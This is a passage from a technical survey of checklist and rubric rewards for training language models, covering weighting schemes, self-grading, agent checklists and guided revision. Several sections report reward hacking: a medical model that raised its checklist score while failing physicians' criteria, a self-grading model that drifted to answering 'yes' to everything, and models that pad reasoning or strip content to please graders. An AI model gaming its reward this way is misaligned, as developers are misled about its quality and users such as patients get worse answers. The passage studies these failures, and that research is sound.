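The training prompts contained no mathematics, yet the checklist-trained models improved on all three mathematics tests. With the 120B judge, the checklist-trained model also outscored the model trained on single verdicts, 90.20 to 88.00 on MATH500 and 40.00 to 39.17 on AIME 2024. Dash and colleagues suggest that partial credit is more informative when a task rewards partial progress.

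The AIME difference means very little, since each year's test has only 30 problems. The MATH500 difference of 11 problems out of 500 is more interesting, but it still comes from one run of each kind. The exact rule-based rewards barely changed the MATH500 score, so following format rules better doesn't seem to explain the difference. Perhaps generated lists include items on whether the content is correct, and those encourage more careful reasoning. On Cohere's website, Dash and colleagues describe the mathematics results as a check that training did no harm, which is a reasonable reading.

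### Beyond format rules

All of Soft-RLVR's results come from one seven-billion-parameter model and one type of task. IFEval-style constraints suit checklists unusually well because they are separate, clearly stated and roughly equal in importance. Partial credit has done serious damage in medical advice, which is a very different kind of task.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a weighted sum of checklist items as the reward. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the model's score on similar items rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the response made the right decision for the patient. Its responses became four times as long. The model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

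The paper's explanation is that a summed reward gives credit for each item regardless of its difficulty. Reminding someone to drink water can add as much to the reward as recognising an emergency, and it is far easier. The researchers confirmed this before any training by editing 300 answers. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

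They then kept the wording of the items and changed how the reward combined them. Grouping the items and giving credit only when a whole group passed recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge read the complete list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40% of it, so in this case a single judgment worked better than item-by-item partial credit. The theorem doesn't cover this failure because it compares rewards for a given response and can't predict which responses a model will learn to write once easy items are worth as much as hard ones.

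Splitting a verdict into separate criteria can still help on open-ended tasks if the reward is calculated differently. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the model compares pairs of the model's stories on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The resulting model won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained one. A model trained on one overall score per story, from a judge given all the criteria, won 57.5%. The two methods differ in several ways, so the gain may come more from the pairwise comparisons or the changing criteria than from the splitting.

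## Adaptive weights, self-grading and checklists for agents

A checklist item with a fixed weight counts as much at the end of training as at the start, even if the model now passes it every time. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, who also developed TICK, introduced DIVA (discriminative variance weighting) in *Check Your Work* (2026). DIVA recalculates the weights for each group of responses and gives the most weight to items that some responses pass and others fail.

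### Weights that depend on the responses

Let $p_k$ be the share of a group's responses that pass item $k$. With yes/no answers, the variance of the item is $V_k=p_k(1-p_k)$, and the reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_k V_k\,y_{ik}}{\sum_k V_k},$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if the response passes item $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A tiny constant added to each variance prevents division by zero when no item varies. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Paris instruction:

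| Response | Three bullets | About Paris | No "travel" | Pass rate | DIVA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| D | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Variance of the item | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | | |

All four responses are about Paris, so that item gets no weight. This alone makes no difference to GRPO, but the change in the relative weights of the other two items does. B, C and D have the same pass rate, but DIVA ranks C above B and D because the "travel" item splits the group more evenly than the bullet item does.

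If all four responses had used the word "travel", the ban would get no weight, and a response with three bullets about Paris would earn a reward of 1 despite using the banned word. GRPO can't learn about the ban from such a group under fixed weights either. But with DIVA, the reward no longer shows whether a response is acceptable, so a developer can't use it to compare prompts or track progress.

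An important item that varies only a little is more dangerous, because the formula ignores importance and a less important item that varies more can outweigh it. Suppose a model writes eight recipes for someone with a peanut allergy. Seven are safe, and four give a cooking time. The variances are 0.11 for the allergy item and 0.25 for the cooking time. With weights proportional to these variances, an unsafe recipe with a cooking time scores 0.70, and a safe one without it scores 0.30.

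Cook and colleagues say that DIVA keeps trivial and redundant items from diluting the reward. The formula does remove trivial items, but two copies of the "travel" item would have the same variance and would both count. The formula would also give nearly the maximum weight to an unclear item that the judge answers almost at random.

Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in training with Qwen3-8B, and better results than both earlier checklist methods and reward models that give one overall score.

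A later comparison was less favourable. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with several rewards on four datasets, mostly of medical and scientific questions. The scores are the average share of the available points that each model earned:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.0 |
| Fixed weights | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
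| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Item response theory | 75.5 |

DIVA scored slightly below fixed weights, but each method had only one training run, and the test favours fixed weights because it counts the same points they reward. Still, between 52% and 81% of checklist items got the same answer for every response in a group, so DIVA often bases its reward on a minority of the checklist.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents POW3R, which starts with human-assigned weights and multiplies each by a factor that rises with the spread of the item's answers. The factor stays within set limits, so an allergy item can't lose all its weight just because most responses pass it. Tyagi and colleagues evaluate the trained model with the original human weights. POW3R seems a better compromise than DIVA, because an item's importance is separate from how much a model can currently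 learn from it.

Yazdani and colleagues borrow item response theory from exam scoring. A small network predicts how difficult each checklist item is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is the overall quality that best explains the full set of checklist answers for a response, so two responses that earn the same points can get different rewards. Compared with fixed weights, this method raised the share of items satisfied by 1.7 points with Qwen3.5-4B and by 0.1 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but lowered it by 0.2 with Qwen3.5-2B.

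Its more dependable benefit may be faster training. On the medical data, the judge took about 24 minutes of a typical 38-minute training step. Yazdani and colleagues used the predicted difficulties to grade only the most informative half of the items, which shortened steps by about a quarter. Qwen3.5-4B trained this way still scored within 0.1 points of the version trained with fixed weights and every item graded.

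Two studies from October 2026 reach different conclusions about how much weights matter when the aim is only to score responses. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives cases where equal weights let several minor items outweigh an essential one. It estimates weights from the prompt and the list alone, so they stay the same for every response to that prompt. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and the judge's answers fixed and changed only how the answers were combined. Neither a tree nor the weighting from Shen and colleagues' refined lists gave a consistent improvement, which suggests that writing good items is a better use of effort.

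### When a model grades itself

Soft-SVeRL has the model in training grade its own responses instead of using a separate judge. The model grades against checklists that DeepSeek R1 wrote in advance. Self-grading saves computation and is possible even when no stronger model is available as a judge.

When a model grades its own responses, its reward can rise even if the responses don't improve. For the Paris response that contains "travel", the model can learn either to leave the word out or to answer "yes" when asked whether the response avoids it. Either change raises the reward from 2/3 to 1. With a separate judge, training the model doesn't change how the items are graded, so the response has to change. Dash and colleagues add that the model is likely to be overconfident about the sort of response it finds easiest to write, because the same parameters write and grade it.

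Without safeguards, the model drifted towards answering "yes" to everything. Its measured reward improved, but its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 after 400 steps. Once every answer is "yes", every response in a group gets the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for favouring good responses over bad ones.

Dash and colleagues use three safeguards. The first is a set of labelled examples, each with a prompt, a response, a checklist item and the correct answer. The model practises grading these during training and earns a reward for matching the label, so what counts as a "yes" doesn't depend only on its own opinion.

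They also replay the model's recent responses as grading practice. These responses have no human labels, so the model's repeated votes are used instead. An item with at least 75% "yes" votes becomes a positive example, one with at most 37.5% becomes a negative example, and the rest are left out. Replay keeps the practice close to what the model currently writes, but if the model is confidently wrong about "travelling", its mistake becomes a training label.

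The remaining safeguard is a penalty on "yes" votes. It applies to responses that fail at least one item, and covers every item on them that got at least one "yes". This is a blunt tool. On the Paris response, the model may correctly say that there are three bullets and that they are about Paris, and the penalty discourages those answers too. This probably explains why a large penalty did worse than a small one:

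| Training (100 steps) | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Labelled and replayed examples, three votes | 76.27 |
| Labelled and replayed examples, eight votes | 77.02 |

The best run gained only 3.1 points. Training with the separate 20-billion-parameter judge reached 82.41, but that took 200 steps and the stabilised runs stopped at 100, so the comparison is unfair to self-grading. More importantly, the collapse was measured over 400 steps, so the stabilised runs don't show that the safeguards would keep working for a full training run.

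Despite its name, the method also depends on correct labels from outside and a stronger model to write the checklists. Some of the gain may come from teaching the model to grade, since the untrained model judged too poorly to produce any improvement.

### Checklists for agents that use tools

An *agent* is a model that takes actions, such as searching a database or booking a flight, while working for a user. Its work is harder to grade than a single response because a mistake in an early tool call may not show until much later. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), from Zoom and several universities, introduce a method of the same name that gives every turn of a conversation its own checklist. A turn starts with a user's message and ends with the agent's reply, and it can include many steps.

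Zhang and colleagues filtered 310,000 synthetic dialogues down to 30,000 and chose 8,000 of the more complex ones for reinforcement learning. To make the checklists, GPT-5 read each recorded dialogue, identified what the user wanted in each turn, and split it into yes/no items. This cost about \$0.10 per conversation.

Each item is more detailed than those on the Paris list. In one recording, the payment on a van exceeds the user's \$500 target, and one item tests whether the agent suggests cheaper options instead of writing a caption. The item includes a reference to the relevant passage in the recording, the criteria for a pass, and examples of failure. It also lists another item that the agent must satisfy first, and it carries 20% of the turn's weight.

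Some items are strict, meaning that the conversation stops if the agent fails them. This is necessary because the user's messages come from the recording and don't adapt. If the agent wrote the caption anyway, the next message might make no sense. A drawback of the fixed recording is that an agent that solves the problem in a different but valid way could fail items based on the original solution.

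The tools are simulated too. If the agent makes exactly the same call as in the recording, it gets the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model generates a plausible one. This let the researchers train with more than 5,000 tools without building any of them.

After every step, a judge reads the conversation so far and answers each item for the current turn. The agent earns an item's weight once, at the step where the answer changes from "no" to "yes", and only if the items it depends on were satisfied before that step. This question dependency stops the agent from earning credit for suggesting cheaper vans before it has established that the first one is too expensive. Taken literally, however, the formula gives no credit for the dependent item if a single reply satisfies both.

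Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of assigning the rewards:

- **By conversation.** The turn scores are averaged, and every step gets the same advantage.
- **By turn.** Each turn is compared with the same turn in the other attempts.
- **By step.** A step gets credit for an item satisfied then or later in the turn, as long as its prerequisites were already in place. If finding a price takes two searches, both get credit.

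Assigning rewards by step produced the fastest improvement at first, but training then collapsed earliest and most severely. Assigning them by conversation produced slower improvement that continued. The researchers attribute this to random errors by the judge and the simulated tools, because finer rewards pass more of those errors into training. They therefore kept the detailed checklist items but gave each conversation one reward, and compared 48 attempts at a time, which worked better than 24.

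The main experiment started with an eight-billion-parameter base model that had learned to imitate 8,000 other recordings. Further training used either imitation or CM2 on the same set of complex conversations. BFCL tests tool calls, and the other two benchmarks simulate users who need help with tasks:

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
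| After initial imitation | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| With more imitation | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| With CM2 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The judge (30B, with 3B active) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |
| An existing 8B reasoning model | 32.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 65.5 |

CM2 scored at least eight points higher than further imitation on all four tests. It also outscored its own judge on three of them, which suggests that a model can recognise a completed step more reliably than it can carry out the whole task. GPT-5's checklists probably also helped by specifying what the judge should look for.

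CM2 may have done poorly on τ²-Bench because the benchmark's conversations can run to 200 turns, while its training stopped at 30. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the existing reasoning model on 5,000 conversations designed to resemble τ²-Bench. CM2 raised the model's average score from 32.0 to 41.4, while imitation raised it to 32.8. The score on the telecom tasks rose from 22.4 to 37.0, even though the training data didn't include the telecom tools.

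None of these comparisons includes reinforcement learning with a different reward. They show that CM2 works better than imitation, but using a single judgment of each conversation as the reward might have produced some of the same gains.

### Checklists for reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but most rewards depend only on the answer. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists for the reasoning instead. *Judging the Judges* is by a different group.

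For each of 13,827 training questions, GPT-4o read a preferred answer and a rejected one and inferred a list of what the better answer had taken into account. The lists average five items. One item covers how much space something needs and whether it suits a person's living conditions. The items are topics to consider, not yes/no questions, and a judge grades how well the reasoning deals with each one on a five-level scale from 2 to 10.

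Good reasoning and good answers tend to go together. The correlation between the two scores was between 0.46 and 0.50, so simply adding them would partly reward the same thing twice. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues first turn the average item score $\bar s$ into a reward that starts above "adequate":

$$c=\max\!\left(\frac{\bar s-6}{4},\,0\right).$$

They then subtract the part they would expect from the answer's quality. If $r$ is a reward model's score for the answer, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a running average of the ratio $c/r$, the surplus is

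$$u=\max(c-\alpha r,\,0).$$

The final reward is $0.9r+0.05u$, plus 0.1 if the response has the right format. Suppose the answers in two responses both score 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.8, and the reasoning scores average 8 and 9. The values of $c$ are 0.5 and 0.75, so the surpluses are 0.02 and 0.27. The second response's reward is only 0.0125 higher, but this can still matter because DAPO, the variant of GRPO used for training, divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The checklist therefore has the most influence when the answers are about equally good.

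Liu and colleagues trained five models with between three and eight billion parameters, with and without the reasoning reward. GPT-4.1 then compared their answers to 480 questions from three test sets. The "lead" is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, averaged over the sets, and the intervals come from pooling all the questions:

| Model | Lead from the reasoning reward | 95% interval |
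|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 | 0.2 to 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.9 | 1.9 to 17.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 9.3 | 0.6 to 16.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7.7 | −0.6 to 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 7.8 | −1.5 to 14.6 |

Two of the five intervals include zero and the other three barely exclude it, but five leads in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them. The reasoning reward also gave every model its best score on length-corrected AlpacaEval, beating the better of DPO and ordinary DAPO by 0.02 to 1.5 points.

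The subtraction seems to help, as models trained with it beat those trained on the unadjusted checklist reward by 1.7 to 8.8 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, lists written for each question also did better than both one shared list of seven items and a general score for the reasoning.

It is less clear that the models reason better. Their reasoning became longer while their answers stayed about the same length. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model is asked about problems in education and plans to consider different stakeholders and make sure the answer is comprehensive. A judge checking for those considerations will reward the plan whether or not the model follows it, although in this case the answer was broader. Rewarding particular content in the reasoning also makes it weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model can learn to write what the judge rewards.

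### What companies have disclosed

Several AI companies have published research on training with checklists or rubrics written for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* came from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, and Soft-SVeRL came from Cohere. Yazdani did the work on item response theory as an intern at Microsoft, and Scale AI developed POW3R.

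Cohere discloses the most about its procedure, including the prompts for writing and grading the checklists and the main training settings. Zoom's paper is clearest about how much compute it takes to train an agent this way. Training an eight-billion-parameter model took 64 GPUs 680 hours, or about 43,500 GPU-hours. At \$0.10 per conversation, writing the checklists for all 8,000 conversations would have cost only about \$800.

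These papers describe experiments on small models, mostly with eight billion parameters or fewer, not the training of the companies' main products. They show that the companies are studying checklist rewards, but not how much the leading models depend on them.

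## Which instruction-following failures checklist training corrects

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* breaks down Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's strict success on FollowBench by type of constraint, with and without RLCF. It also gives the results for other kinds of training and for versions of RLCF that used only the judge or only the checking programs:

| Training | Content | Format | Style | Situation |
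|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 52.8 | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| ArmoRM | 58.4 | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 |
| Distillation | 57.6 | 61.3 | 85.3 | 80.0 |
| RLCF, programs only | 59.2 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| RLCF, judge only | 55.2 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 |
| RLCF | 66.4 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 |

RLCF improved all four types, but only by a few instructions each. The content scores are all multiples of 0.8, which implies 125 content instructions, so the 6.4-point gain is eight instructions. By the same reasoning, the gains are about six instructions on format, five on style and two on situation. Chance alone can move a content score by about four points either way, so the results for any one type are much less certain than the overall improvement.

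### Ignored qualifiers on content

The RLCF paper illustrates content constraints with a question about how strong economic data might affect the US Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, where the answer should also consider inflation over the same period. A fluent answer about jobs and growth that never mentions inflation would fail this constraint, but a reward model might still score it highly because nothing in it is wrong. A checklist would probably include an item on inflation, so the omission would lower the response's score.

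The results fit this account. RLCF was the only training method in the table that raised the content score, while training with Skywork lowered it by 7.2 points.

Training on automatically verifiable rewards can also make a model worse at following content constraints. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), which trains this way, raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on FollowBench's style constraints from 72.0 to 81.3 but lowered its score on content constraints from 57.6 to 48.8. A 32-billion-parameter version's content score rose slightly, from 69.6 to 71.2, so larger models may not have the same problem.

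Training can cause a model to omit the content of a response entirely. *LIFT* trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a dataset whose programs check for things like required words but not whether the response answers the request. After 180 steps, the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses contained only the required words. The model's IFBench score still rose from 27.0 to 43.0, while its AdvancedIF score fell from 39.2 to 37.4.

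With the researchers' own training tasks, which also reward responses for meeting judged content items, the responses didn't collapse and the AdvancedIF score rose by less than a point, to 40.1. The content items therefore seem to have prevented damage more than they taught a general skill.

### Format errors and the checking programs

RLCF did better on format without checking programs, even though format errors are the failures such programs should catch best. This may be because its programs weren't always exact.

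Accurate checking programs may work much better. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for the number of constraints they satisfied and used only programs to check the constraints. Six annotators spent four weeks reviewing the instructions and the code. After training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 72.3 to 91.9 on format constraints and from 69.9 to 92.2 on length constraints. But the test instructions came from the same generator as the training instructions, and the model gained only 4.3 points on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure.

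The content results from RLCF's ablation are harder to explain. The untrained model scored 60.0 on content. Training with programs alone lowered the score to 59.2, and training with the judge alone lowered it to 55.2, but training with both raised it to 66.4. Adding programs to the judge therefore raised the score by about 11 points, even though no simple program can tell whether an answer properly considers inflation, for example.

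One possible reason is that RLCF keeps the training pairs that differ most on any one checklist item, and a program's result can move an item's score by 50 points. Adding programs therefore changes which pairs the model learns from, and so what it learns about content. The difference could also be partly noise, since it amounts to 14 instructions.

RLCF, the complete method, leads overall only because of its score on content. Averaged over the other three types, it scores 78.2, compared with 78.4 for programs alone and 80.0 for the judge alone. A developer who cares mostly about format and style could reasonably leave the programs out.

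### Style and situation

Before RLCF, the model already satisfied most style constraints, and the training raised its style score from 87.3 to 90.7. Training with programs alone produced the same score, although a program can't check whether a letter sounds friendly. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on a judge grading style items. The model may have become better at following instructions in general.

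Of the four constraint types, RLCF gained least on situation constraints, which give background about the user or setting. The score rose from 78.1 to 80.0, the same score distillation reached. Training with the two reward models lowered it by 3.4 and 6.3 points, so RLCF's main advantage on this type was that it did not lower the score.

### Losing track as constraints accumulate

FollowBench adds one constraint at each level, so its results also show how RLCF affects longer instructions:

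| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success, untrained | 87.4 | 80.6 | 72.3 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Strict success, RLCF | 88.6 | 85.2 | 75.8 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Constraints satisfied, untrained | 87.4 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| Constraints satisfied, RLCF | 88.6 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 79.9 | 81.0 |

The largest gain in strict success, 7.4 points, came at level 5. Skywork gained only 2.1 points there, and ArmoRM lost 4.7.

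At level 5, the share of responses that satisfied all five constraints rose by 7.4 points, while the share of constraints satisfied rose by only 2.0 points. These figures would be consistent if RLCF mostly fixed near misses. A response that goes from four constraints to five raises its own share by 20 points, so if 7.4% of responses did this, the average would rise by about 1.5 points. That leaves little room for improvement among the responses that failed several constraints.

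RLCF did less well when training started from the base model. It raised strict success at level 5 from 19.5 to 28.3, while RLCF without programs reached 36.3 and supervised fine-tuning reached 40.3.

Ye and colleagues found much larger gains on instructions with many constraints. Their easiest level has one type of constraint and their hardest has four, with up to eight separate requirements. Qwen3-8B improved from 87.7 to 94.3 on the easiest level and from 31.0 to 82.0 on the hardest. The training and test instructions are similar here too, but that can't easily explain why the hardest level improved so much more.

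Training on long checklists may also help models keep following instructions during a conversation. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 single requests with expert-written checklists, then tested it on AdvancedIF and on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. These are the shares of tasks it passed:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: single requests | 34.1 | 40.1 |
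| AdvancedIF: instructions from earlier turns | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| AdvancedIF: system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| MultiChallenge: retaining instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |
| MultiChallenge: staying consistent | 33.5 | 44.0 |

The biggest gains were on conversations and system prompts, even though the training data contained neither. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 19 requirements in one message takes the same skill as keeping track of requirements spread over many turns. Their explanation fits the ComplexIF results, where models had trouble combining constraints but not remembering early ones. It is still untested, and the figures come from one training run.

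Recent large models have less of this problem to correct. *LIFT* measured how a model's score on one section of a document changed as the researchers added constraints to other sections. Each increase in the number of constraints lowered the score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Constraints that apply to a whole response are still difficult. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section and 0.71 when every constraint applied to the entire text.

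### One translation and four graders

In the RLCF paper's Spanish translation example, the single-verdict judge and the checking program both gave full marks to the string of fragments, while Skywork and the judge with the checklist gave it 0.

Because RLCF averages the program's result with the judge's score, the program's mistake affects the total. The checklist gives equal weight to whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. Suppose the program checks only the language, and the judge gives each response the same score on both items. If we leave out the universal item, the checklist still ranks the responses correctly, with about 96 points out of 100 for the correct translation, but it gives 25 points to the nonsensical fragments.

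### Do checklists make a model follow the whole instruction?

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* proposes that checklist training encourages a model to attend to the full instruction, while other feedback may encourage it to attend to only parts of it. The main evidence is that the model improves on content constraints, which are easy to overlook in an otherwise good answer. The gain at level 5 is also consistent with this explanation.

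The ablation is evidence against the hypothesis that grading the whole instruction is enough to make the model follow it. If that were true, the content score should have improved when RLCF used only the judge, because it still graded every checklist item. The score fell to 55.2.

The paper also cites its scored examples as evidence that a single-verdict judge often fails to respond to major changes in the prompt, but each example compares two responses to the *same* prompt. The Spanish example shows that the judge overlooked a terrible response, not that it ignored part of an instruction.

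Ye and colleagues looked inside their models and found that training changed the attention modules most, which control how much each piece of the input affects the output. In a few examples, phrases such as "5 words" influenced the output more after training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Replay Failures as Successes*. However, both groups show only selected examples, and neither compared its models with one trained on a reward model's scores. Their results make the hypothesis more plausible but don't show that checklists are better than other feedback in this respect.

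Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind CM2) also trained models to notice differences between instructions. When a response fails some constraints, their method deletes those constraints from the instruction and counts the response as a success on the shorter version. The Paris response containing "travel" would score 0 on the original instruction and 1 on a version without the ban, so the model has to take account of the ban to learn from the two scores.

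This method scored highest in 20 of 21 comparisons across three models and seven benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the IFEval score from 72.6 to 81.0, while ordinary partial credit raised it to 77.3. Some of the advantage may come from having more successful examples to learn from, but the result suggests that partial credit alone leaves a model less sensitive to the instruction than it could be.

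Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by changing the instruction and checking whether the response changes with it. They could train one copy of a model with a checklist, another with a single verdict and a third with a reward model, using the same responses each time. They could then ask each copy the interest-rate question with and without the request to consider inflation. A model that follows the whole instruction should discuss inflation more often when asked to, whereas a model that has learned to mention inflation in every answer about interest rates would satisfy the checklist item while ignoring the request.

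The researchers could also measure attention across many prompts instead of relying on examples. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) averages the attention a model gives to the words of each constraint while it writes. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) adds a comparison with chance. It finds the smallest set of words, or parts of words, that receives half the model's attention, then divides the constraints' share of that set by their share of the full text. If constraints make up 20% of the text and 30% of the set, the score is 1.5. But a model can attend to a constraint and still break it, so attention scores can't replace the test with changed instructions.

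### What the training leaves uncorrected

**Unstated needs.** Training can correct a failure only if a checklist item covers it, and checklist generators often miss what a user needs but doesn't say. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which model-written criteria were about 27 points less accurate than human-written ones when the same judge used both. Their own checklists include both explicit and implicit requirements, and Qwen3-4B's pass rate on them rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. This pass rate combines the two kinds, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on the implicit ones.

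Safety is a separate problem because a checklist normally rewards doing what the user asked. A checklist can enforce a safety rule if a developer writes the rule into the instructions, as in some of the system prompts in AdvancedIF (He et al.), but it doesn't protect against harmful requests that those rules don't cover.

Some qualities also don't divide into checklist items. An answer to the interest-rate question could satisfy items on jobs, growth and inflation without weighing the three effects against each other to reach a sensible conclusion. A generator could add an item on whether the conclusion is sensible, but scoring it takes the same broad judgment as a single verdict on the whole answer.

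Following constraints better also doesn't necessarily make a model better at solving problems. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its score on MATH-500 stayed at 76.6, and its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, went from 36.4 to 35.9.

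## Revising and selecting responses with a checklist

Developers can also use a checklist to improve a model's responses without changing its weights, though this takes extra computation on each request. In *guided refinement*, a judge grades the model's draft on each checklist item, and the model revises the draft to meet the items it failed. In *best-of-N selection*, the model writes N responses to the same request, and the developer keeps the one with the best checklist score.

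### One example of each

The judge answers yes, yes and no for the Paris response whose third bullet says that the Métro makes travel across the city quick. The model then gets its draft back with one instruction, to avoid the word "travel", and changes the bullet to say that the Métro crosses the city quickly. The judge has to grade all three items again because a revision can make an item fail that passed before. For example, if the model had also added a fourth bullet, the response would have failed the item on the number of bullets, and the pass rate would still be 2/3. The loop ends when every item passes or the model reaches a set number of drafts.

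For selection, suppose the model writes five responses to the Paris instruction, with pass rates of 2/3, 1/3, 1, 2/3 and 2/3. The developer keeps the third response and discards the rest.

Selection only works if at least one of the responses is good. If every response has a 20% chance of strict success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. But suppose the 20% is an average, and the model succeeds 40% of the time on half of the instructions and never on the other half. Five samples then produce a success on only 46% of instructions, and no number of samples can raise this above 50%. Revision might still help with the other half, because the feedback gives the model information it didn't use in its first draft.

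The two methods need the same number of model calls for the same number of drafts. With one call to write the checklist and one to grade each draft, N drafts take $2N+1$ calls, so five drafts take 11 calls, compared with one for an ordinary response. If the judge grades each of $K$ items separately, the total is $N+NK+1$, or 21 calls for five drafts on the Paris list and 56 on a ten-item list. Revision can stop as soon as a draft passes, but the model has to write the drafts in sequence. Selection always requires all N drafts, but the model can write them at the same time.

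### Earlier methods

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) has a model criticise its own response in free text and then rewrite it. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but the gains on reasoning tasks were modest. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), which reprints these results, attributes the modest gains to models' limited ability to identify errors.

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, added a checklist to this loop. The model writes a response and breaks the instruction into a list of constraints. A critic checks the response against each constraint, and the model revises the response if it fails any. The researchers tested this with Mistral 7B on IFEval and on RealInstruct, a set of 302 requests from real users. They allowed up to ten rounds and varied who wrote the list and who did the grading. These are the rates of strict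 success:

| Source of the list | Grader of the drafts | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| No list (Self-Refine) | Mistral | 77.2 | 59.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral, fine-tuned to grade | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| The dataset | Mistral | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| The dataset | Mistral, fine-tuned to grade | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| The dataset | The benchmark's own grader | 93.7 | 80.4 |

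When Mistral wrote its own list and graded its own drafts, revision didn't help on either test because its grading was too poor to be useful. It could revise well enough when exact checking programs identified its errors, improving by about 20 points on IFEval. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the grader matters more than the list.

The last row is an upper limit because the same grader guided the revisions and decided the final score. All the revised scores are also slightly inflated because the table gives the best round for each setup.

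Revising responses to meet constraints sometimes made them worse in other ways. On IFEval, even with exact feedback, a separate judge of overall quality preferred the original draft in 30.6% of cases and the revision in 20.4%. Revision also increased the total time to generate RealInstruct responses from 2.5 hours to between 5.6 and 11.2 hours, depending on the setup, although only about a quarter of the instructions triggered it.

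### RefineBench

RefineBench, the November 2025 benchmark from Lee and colleagues, tests revision with stronger models and much harder questions. The researchers gave 34 models five turns on each of the benchmark's 1,000 problems, enough for a first draft and up to four revisions. GPT-4.1 graded every draft against the problem's checklist, which has 9.9 items on average.

In the self-refinement condition, the model gets no feedback. After each draft, it is prompted to keep improving its response, or to stop if it finds nothing left to refine. In guided refinement, the prompt lists the checklist items that the last draft failed, with each question turned into an instruction, so "Does the response accurately...?" becomes "The response should accurately...".

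The table shows strict success for six of the models:

| Model | First draft | Fifth turn, no feedback | Second turn, told the failures | Fifth turn, told the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
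| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

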